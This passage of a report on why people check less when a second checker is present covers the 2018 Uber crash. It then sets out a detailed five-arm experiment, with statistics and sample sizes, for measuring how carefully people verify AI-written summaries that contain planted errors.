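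A team could work this way for years without a visible failure, and each uneventful filing would make checking a colleague's citations seem less necessary. In the Berlin control-room experiment, people with a partner also checked less over time while the machine continued to be right. But the review covered only what the lawyers filed, so it cannot show how many errors they had caught in drafts.

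### Uber's second operator

A fatal crash in 2018 shows what can happen when a company removes the second person. On the night of 18 March, an Uber test vehicle driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman crossing the road with a bicycle. The operator behind the wheel was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary, but she had been looking at her phone.

Until a few months before the crash, Uber put two operators in each test vehicle. The one in the driver's seat watched the road, while the one in the passenger seat followed what the system was detecting and labelled events for engineers to study later. Uber then switched to a single operator, who had to watch the road and label events.

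In its 2019 report on the crash, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber could review operators' behaviour after a drive but rarely did. It also found that removing the second operator had made this weak oversight worse.

The two operators were not checking in parallel, because the second had a different main job. A colleague in the passenger seat might still have looked up in time to see the woman. He might also have kept the operator from being distracted, since she is less likely to look at her phone when someone beside her can see it. A camera could discourage her too, but only if she expected somebody to watch the recording.

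However, a single crash cannot show how much safer two operators would have been. Measuring the difference would require comparing how often operators looked away, and how often they missed hazards, with and without a colleague over similar distances. Even that comparison would not separate the effect of losing a colleague from the effect of having more to do, because the change also gave the remaining operator an extra task.

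## Designing an experiment with paired participants

A single experiment with five groups, or arms, could have people check AI-written text alone or with a partner, plant errors in that text and record which sources each person opens. None of the experiments described so far did all three. This design could also separate the effect of having a partner from the effects of losing individual credit and of being watched.

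### The task

Each participant reviews 40 summaries of news stories or company reports. A current AI system wrote the summaries, which are about ten sentences long. Participants can open the source with one click, which counts as a check. They then either approve the summary or mark the sentence that is wrong. Eight summaries contain a planted error.

The errors in the AI output should be ones that participants can find only by checking the source. A participant might already know that a summary is wrong to date the first moon landing to 1996, but would have to look up a firm's profit to tell that it was £2.4 million and not £4.2 million. Asking participants to mark the sentence that contains the error also makes lucky guesses rare.

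Skipping a source has to benefit participants, or almost all of them will open all 40. In the Berlin control-room experiments, each check took time from two other jobs. A simpler method is to pay a flat fee and let people leave when they finish, with partners in separate rooms so that neither sees the other go. A flat fee also keeps pay the same in every arm. If some people earned a bonus for their own score and others for their pair's score, the experimenters could not separate the effect of the bonus from the effect of reporting the scores.

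The experimenters must first check every summary, because the AI system may have made mistakes that nobody planted. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited 41,331 news summaries from the AI tools in three web browsers. On average, 2.5% of a summary's sentences contradicted the article, and another 14.7% made claims that could be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. If a careful participant marked one of those unverifiable sentences, the experimenters would wrongly score it as a false alarm. They should remove such sentences before the experiment starts.

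Writing a correct and a faulty version of every summary also helps. The experimenters can then make five lists, each using the faulty versions of a different eight summaries, and give both members of a pair the same list. Every summary is then wrong for about a fifth of the participants, so the results don't depend on eight particular errors.

### The five arms

Participants in every arm learn that a supervisor will receive a score after the session. The arms differ in who else checks the summaries and what the supervisor sees.

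| Arm | Who else checks the same summaries | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nobody | The person's own score |
| B | A partner | Only the pair's joint score |
| C | A partner | Each person's score |
| D | A partner, and each can see the other's checks live | Each person's score |
| E | An AI system | Only the joint score of the person and the AI system |

Partners check in parallel and cannot talk or see which sentences the other has marked. An error counts towards the joint score if either partner marks it.

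**B−A** measures the total effect of adding a partner when nobody will learn who found what. People in B gain a partner and also lose individual credit and blame. Comparing C with A helps separate these two changes, because the supervisor sees individual scores in both conditions.

**C−B** isolates the effect of identifiability, because people in both arms have a partner but only those in C know that the supervisor will see what each person found. A sixth arm, in which people work alone and nobody sees their scores, would show whether reporting scores makes everyone check more or only people with partners.

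D−C is meant to isolate the effect of being watched by a partner. But a participant who sees that her partner has opened the source for summary 7 may skip it and open another, which is a sensible way to divide the work rather than an effect of being watched. To prevent this, the screen should show a partner's check only after both people have finished with that summary, so that each still knows the other will see what they did.

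**E−B** shows whether it matters that the second checker is human. People may expect an AI system to catch more errors than a person, and this alone could make them check less. The experimenters can give both groups about the same figure for the share of errors the second checker catches, and make it accurate by choosing an AI that performs about as well as people did in a pilot study. They should also ask participants how many errors they expected the second checker to catch, since some may not believe the figure.

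The experimenters need to tell participants who has final responsibility. If participants think that the supervisor will reread the summaries, even people in A will believe they have a second checker. The instructions should therefore state that nobody will check the summaries afterwards, and that partners in B, C and D are equally responsible for them. Many firms have one person sign off the work, so a later experiment could name one partner as the signatory and compare the two roles.

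### Real or scripted partners

The Berlin studies simulated the partnership, and the participants' computers were not connected. Cymek had participants log in together, and an icon flashed whenever the computers were supposedly exchanging files. Second inspectors waited about eight minutes before the main task, as if for their partner's first batch. The researchers had scripted any marks they saw from the first inspector.

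Scripting the partner's behavior lets experimenters give every participant the same partner, decide how reliable that partner seems, and avoid partners who arrive late or leave early. Participants also cannot influence one another, which simplifies the statistics. But a scripted partner cannot respond to what a participant does, and because no two participants work together, the experimenters can only estimate how often a pair would catch an error.

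Scripting the partner also requires deception, which an ethics committee has to approve and the experimenters have to explain to participants afterwards. Before explaining it, they should ask whether participants believed the partner was real, because those who didn't were in effect working alone. Students who have taken part may also tell others in the participant pool about the deception.

Scripting the partner gains very little in B and C. Partners there never see each other's work, so participants can't tell a real partner from an imaginary one. The experimenters can recruit two people and combine their scores, and everything they say about the partnership will be true. E also needs no deception if a real AI system checks the summaries.

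Scripting the partner is more useful in D, where participants see what their partner does. A real partner might open 38 sources or 12, and people may respond very differently to each. After running D with real pairs, the experimenters could show new participants a scripted partner who checks either nearly everything or very little.

Participants need a debriefing even if the study uses no fake partner, because they have read false statements about real companies and events. They should leave with a list of the planted errors and the correct facts.

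### Strangers or colleagues

Strangers are easier to recruit than colleagues and know nothing about each other's ability. But they may never meet again, so looking careless has few consequences for them. Colleagues have reputations to protect, but they may also trust each other enough to check less.

Strangers are the better choice for a first experiment, because any drop in checking from A to B would then not depend on a particular friendship. The case for colleagues is strongest in D, where the risk to someone's reputation is the main reason to expect an effect. If the experimenters use colleagues, they should recruit them in pairs for every arm, including A. Otherwise everyone in the paired arms would have a willing colleague, but not everyone working alone would.

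### When a partner doesn't arrive

Missing partners can undo random assignment. In the reoffending experiment, Chiang and colleagues moved people to the solo condition if they had waited more than five minutes for a group. They also tried to form only groups of three. The 43 pairs in their results were trios that had lost a member because someone left or the software removed someone who had been inactive for more than two minutes.

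The solution is to randomise participants after pairing them. The experimenters admit people to a waiting room and, once two are ready, assign both to the same arm. Pairs assigned to A or E then work separately. Everyone in the experiment has waited until a second person was available, so the arms don't differ in punctuality or patience. Anyone left without a partner is paid a fee for turning up and goes home.

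Some people will leave partway through. In arms B and C, the remaining partner won't know and can finish normally. That person's checks still count, but the pair has no joint score. In arm D the departure is visible, so the experimenters should analyse the remaining partner's work only up to that point. They should report how many people left each arm, because a higher number in one arm could bias the comparison.

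Recruitment can bias the comparison even earlier. *Lean back or lean in?* advertised its two conditions as separate studies, one on human-robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, so that students would know whether they would work with a robot. Students who chose the robot study may have differed from the others, for example by trusting robots more. A single advertisement for all five arms avoids this problem.

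### How many errors to plant

The error rate of current AI systems' summaries depends on what counts as an error. In their audit, Xia and colleagues looked more closely at 90 summaries, which averaged about ten sentences each. If 2.5% of sentences contradict the source and errors occur independently, about 22% of ten-sentence summaries contain at least one contradiction, which is close to the 20% in this design. But they also found that most inaccuracies came from imprecise wording or added context, not invented facts, so probably far fewer than 20% of summaries contain an error that would matter to a reader.

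People miss more errors when errors are rare, so an experiment with too many errors will make checkers look better than they are. It may also hide loafing, since people who keep finding mistakes have less reason to relax. But if only 2% of summaries contained a serious error, the experimenters would need 400 summaries to include eight.

Planting eight errors in 40 summaries is a compromise, and the experimenters can test how much it matters by running A and B again with only one error. One error is too few to measure detection well, but this version would still measure checking, because people can open a source whether or not the summary is wrong. If the gap in checking between A and B is wider when errors are rare, the main experiment has underestimated loafing.

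The experimenters should tell participants only that the AI system sometimes makes mistakes, not how many to expect. They should spread the errors evenly, with two in each quarter of the session. An early error does not necessarily make people more careful for long. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, and found no significant effect on how people handled the next seven.

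The planted errors should resemble those that AI systems make. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five AI models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The models' summaries were less factually reliable, particularly where a statement required reasoning or combined several parts of the source. Some planted errors should therefore be of this kind. For example, if a source reports that an insurer's profits rose and that it received fewer claims, the summary could say that the fall in claims caused the rise in profits. Other errors can be simple, such as a figure from the wrong year.

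Judges also found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent than the human ones. A clumsily inserted error would stand out in such coherent text, so the experimenters should have the AI system write the faulty sentences too.

### Long sessions and room to improve

At about two minutes per summary, the session lasts 80 minutes. A much shorter session could miss the effect, because in the Berlin control room the gap between people working alone and people with a partner grew over time. The experimenters should compare the arms in each quarter of the session as well as overall.

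The task must also be neither too easy nor too hard. If people working alone already open 39 of the 40 sources, a partner can hardly make them check more. This ceiling effect prevented the early Berlin experiments from comparing pairs with individuals. A task that is too hard causes the opposite problem, because people who find almost nothing alone can hardly do worse with a partner.

A pilot study with about 20 people working alone can help set the difficulty. A good target is for them to open about 70% of the sources and notice 80% of the errors when they do. They would then catch about 56% of the errors overall, which is close to the 50% at which a second checker can catch the most additional errors. If they open nearly every source, the experimenters can use longer ones.

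### What to measure

The main measure is the share of the 40 sources that each person opens. It is objective and does not directly depend on how difficult the errors are. But people can open a source without reading it, so the software should also record how far they scroll and whether they reach the relevant passage.

Total time on task is a less informative measure of how carefully people check. Beck and colleagues found almost no correlation between time on task and accuracy, although slower people did better once the researchers adjusted for other differences. Someone who spends three minutes on a summary may be reading closely or answering a text message. The time a source is open and active on the screen is a better measure.

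Detection is the share of the eight errors that a person marks. The experimenters should also calculate this share using only the errors for which the person opened the source. If people with a partner open as many sources as people without one but mark fewer of the errors they could have found there, they are probably reading less carefully. The students who worked after a robot in *Lean back or lean in?* showed this pattern. People who open few sources may choose the summaries that already look suspicious, which could bias this second measure.

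False alarms are correct summaries that a person marks as wrong. If detection rises in one arm and false alarms rise just as much, people in that arm may simply be marking more text as wrong.

It is better to ask participants how responsible they felt before they learn their score, because those who already know it may adjust their answer to fit. Participants can rate their own responsibility and the other checker's on separate sliders from 0 to 100, which works better than Chiang and colleagues' pie chart, where adding a partner left a smaller slice for everyone else. Nyilasy and colleagues used such a slider and also asked participants whether their teammate had been a human or an AI system, to check that they had understood.

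The best time to ask is right after the instructions, before anyone has done well or badly. But the question might itself remind people to be careful, so the experimenters can ask a random half of the participants at the start and everyone at the end, then test whether the early question changed how much people checked. They can also ask directly about loafing. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* adapted older questions to find out whether people had left work to an AI agent.

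The experimenters should compare joint detection with detection by single people in A and by nominal pairs drawn from A. Both members of a nominal pair must have had the same list of errors. With 64 people in A spread as evenly as possible over the five lists, there are 378 such pairs. These pairs are not independent, because each person appears in about a dozen of them, so the experimenters should estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling people rather than pairs.

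Before the main task, every participant should also check ten practice summaries alone, without knowing which arm they will join. This shows how careful each person is to begin with. A short survey of attitudes towards AI is useful too, because Beck and colleagues found that these attitudes predicted performance better than anything else they measured. People who were sceptical of AI let fewer wrong suggestions through. The researchers ran their survey a week before the task so that it would not influence how people worked.

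### Why partners are not independent

Most simple statistical tests assume that participants' results are independent, but partners' results may not be. In D, someone who sees her partner skipping sources may start skipping them too, so their totals become more alike. When this happens, 76 people in 38 pairs provide less information than 76 people working separately.

If *r* is the correlation between partners' totals (not between their misses), the experimenters need 1 + *r* times as many people to get the same precision as with independent participants. If two arms of pairs don't truly differ, a test at the 5% level that ignores *r* will wrongly report a difference about 7% of the time when *r* is 0.2 and about 11% when it is 0.5.

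A mixed model deals with this by estimating several sources of variation at once. For each summary, it predicts the log-odds that a person opens the source, meaning the logarithm of the chance that they open it divided by the chance that they don't:

log-odds of opening = arm + position in the session + person + pair + summary

The person term accounts for some people being more careful than others, and the pair term accounts for partners being alike. *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming* included both terms. The summary term accounts for some sources being more tempting to skip than others. The same model can analyse detection, where summaries may differ even more, as Beck and colleagues' results for different types of error suggest. Without the summary term, an effect specific to a few summaries could look like a general one.

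A standard pair term can only account for partners becoming more alike, but they could also become less alike. If one person in D checks a lot and the other responds by checking little, their totals will correlate negatively. The experimenters should use a version of the model that allows a negative correlation.

### Measuring how partners affect each other

The actor-partner model, which psychologists often use to study couples, estimates how far each person's behaviour depends on their own characteristics and on their partner's. Let *x* be the share of sources someone opened during practice and *y* the share they opened in the main task. For partners 1 and 2,

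y₁ = k + a·x₁ + b·x₂ + e₁

y₂ = k + a·x₂ + b·x₁ + e₂

Here *k* is a constant, *a* is the effect of a person's own carefulness, *b* is the effect of their partner's carefulness, and *e₁* and *e₂* represent everything else and may be correlated.

In B and C, *b* should be close to zero, because neither partner can see how careful the other is. If *b* is not close to zero, something has gone wrong, such as partners talking during a break. In D, a positive *b* would mean that careful partners make people more careful. A negative *b* would mean that people do less when their partner is careful and more when their partner is careless, as the social compensation hypothesis predicts.

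The model uses practice scores because partners in D influence each other throughout the main task. If both check a lot, we can't tell from their totals who influenced whom. Nobody had a partner during practice, so one person's practice score can't be a response to the other's behaviour.

### How many people to recruit

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. The test result that Cymek and colleagues reported for the 2016 Berlin experiment implies that a partner reduced checking by about 0.74 standard deviations. Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so planning for an effect of 0.5 or even 0.3 is safer.

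If people vary as much in this task as they did in Berlin, one standard deviation is about 10 of the 40 sources. An effect of 0.5 standard deviations would then be about five sources per person, and an effect of 0.3 would be about three.

For two arms of independent people, the number needed in each arm is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where *d* is the effect in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists). Arms of pairs need 1 + *r* times as many people. The table assumes that *r* is 0.2 and counts people in E as working alone, since their partner is an AI system.

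| Smallest effect to detect | People in A and in E | People in B, in C and in D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 standard deviations | 63 | 76 (38 pairs) | 354 |
| 0.3 standard deviations | 175 | 210 (105 pairs) | 980 |

Because people arrive in twos, A and E each need one more person, which makes 356 or 982 in total.

A correlation of 0.2 is probably too high for strangers in B and C, who can't influence each other. It may be too low for D. If *r* were 0.5 in D, that arm would need 96 people to detect an effect of 0.5. Beck and colleagues allowed for related observations in a similar way, with a factor of 1.25, and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 workers.

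Testing four contrasts also makes it more likely that at least one will be significant by chance. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% significance level by four, which raises the required total from 354 to 504 people for an effect of 0.5, and from 980 to 1,390 for an effect of 0.3.

The practice summaries can reduce the number of participants needed. If the share of sources people open in practice correlates at 0.6 with the share they open later, adjusting for the practice share removes 36% of the variance in the later share. An arm of people working alone could then need about 41 participants instead of 63. Experimenters should measure the correlation in a pilot study before relying on this reduction.

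An experimenter who can recruit only 100 people should drop arms C, D and E. This would leave about 50 people each in A and B, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations. Dividing them among all five arms would leave groups of 20, like Cymek's, which are large enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.9 or more.

Finding an effect on error detection takes more participants than finding an effect on checking, because each person has only eight errors to catch. Someone who catches 56% of errors on average will often catch three or six of the eight by chance. Suppose having a partner reduces the number of sources people open by 0.5 standard deviations, and people still notice 80% of the errors in the sources they open. Detection then falls by about 10 percentage points, which is only 0.4 standard deviations. Finding that drop would take about 100 people working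 alone and 120 working in pairs.

Joint detection is even harder to measure, because each pair provides only one score. With 38 pairs and 64 people working alone, the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 15 percentage points between a pair and one person. If each person catches 56% of errors, a fully independent second checker would add 25 points, which the experiment would probably detect. If the partners' misses correlate at 0.5, the gain is only about 12 points, which the experiment could easily fail to detect. With 105 pairs and 175 people working alone, it could detect a gain of about 9 points.

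### Showing that a partner makes no real difference

A non-significant result, like the one for Skitka's crews, does not show that two arms are the same. An equivalence test is a way to check whether the data rule out every difference large enough to matter.

The experimenters first decide which differences are too small to matter, perhaps anything less than 0.3 standard deviations in either direction, or about three of the 40 sources. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a drop of at least that size and one to rule out a rise. If both are significant, they can conclude that having a partner made no practical difference to checking.

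Showing that any effect of a partner is within set limits takes slightly more people than finding an effect of the same size. For limits of 0.3, the experimenters need 191 people working alone and 230 in pairs to have an 80% chance of success when the true difference is zero. With 63 alone and 76 in pairs, the chance is only about 3%. The smaller experiment can therefore find a fairly large effect of having a partner but can't show that a small one is absent.

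The experimenters should choose these limits before seeing any data and record them in a preregistration, a dated public plan for the study. The plan should also specify the main measure, the planned comparisons, and what happens when a partner leaves. Otherwise, researchers who find no difference in sources opened might test time spent, then scrolling, until they find a significant result.

The plan should also say whose data the experimenters will exclude. Cymek preregistered both of her 2024 experiments and excluded people who raised false alarms on more than 20% of the images without letters. In the second experiment, this removed three people who worked alone, one first inspector, and one second inspector. These numbers are small, but having a partner might itself change how many false alarms people raise, so excluding people for false alarms could distort the comparison. It is safer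 to base exclusions on practice trials completed before people are assigned to an arm.

### What each result would mean

The contrasts are most informative in combination. In this table, "the same" means that the difference passed an equivalence test.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| People in B open fewer sources than people in A, and people in C open the same number as people in A | People loaf when nobody can see their own contribution, and reporting individual scores prevents it |
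| People in B and C both open fewer sources than people in A | Expecting someone else to catch errors reduces checking even when the supervisor will see each person's score |
| People in B open fewer sources than people in A, but pairs in B catch more errors than one person | Partners loaf, but the second checker is still useful |
| People in B open fewer sources than people in A, and pairs in B catch the same share of errors as one person | Loafing, or partners missing the same errors, has cancelled the benefit of the second checker |
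| People in B open the same number of sources as people in A but find fewer errors | People with a partner open sources but read them less carefully |
| People in D open more sources than people in C but find the same share of errors | Being watched makes people look busy without making them more careful |
| Each person in D finds the same share of errors as people in A, but pairs in D catch fewer than nominal pairs | Partners who see each other's checks have started to miss the same errors |
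| People in E open fewer sources than people in B | People leave more of the work to an AI system than to another person |
| People in E open more sources than people in B | People rely less on an AI system, or feel that they alone will get the blame |
| People in B open fewer sources than people in A but feel just as responsible | Social loafing has occurred without any sign of diffusion of responsibility |
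| People in B feel less responsible than people in A but open the same number of sources | Responsibility has diffused without affecting how much people check |

If people in B check less and feel less responsible, that doesn't prove the feeling caused the drop in checking, even if they were asked about it before the task. People who expect a partner to find most of the errors may both feel less responsible and see less point in checking. To test the effect of the feeling, the experimenters would have to change it while keeping the partner and the reporting the same, for example by telling one member of each pair in B that the final decision is theirs.

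### Repeating the experiment at work

A laboratory experiment may underestimate loafing. Participants know that researchers are recording what they do, so even people in B are not truly anonymous. Both Cymek and *Lean back or lean in?* suggest that the effects could be larger in real workplaces.

Airports test screeners at work with software that, as Cymek describes, inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage, giving screeners more targets to find. The insurance firm could plant errors in some of its AI drafts and compare analysts who check alone with analysts who have a partner. It would have to tell staff that some drafts contain test errors, though not which ones, and, before a draft reached a client, remove any test errors the analysts had missed.

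The firm could also run the experiment for months to see whether people check less as they get used to having a partner. But the firm might have only 30 analysts, too few to compare separate groups. Each analyst could instead work alone in some weeks and with a partner in others, in random order. This removes differences between people from the comparison, although habits from a week with a partner could carry over into the next week alone.
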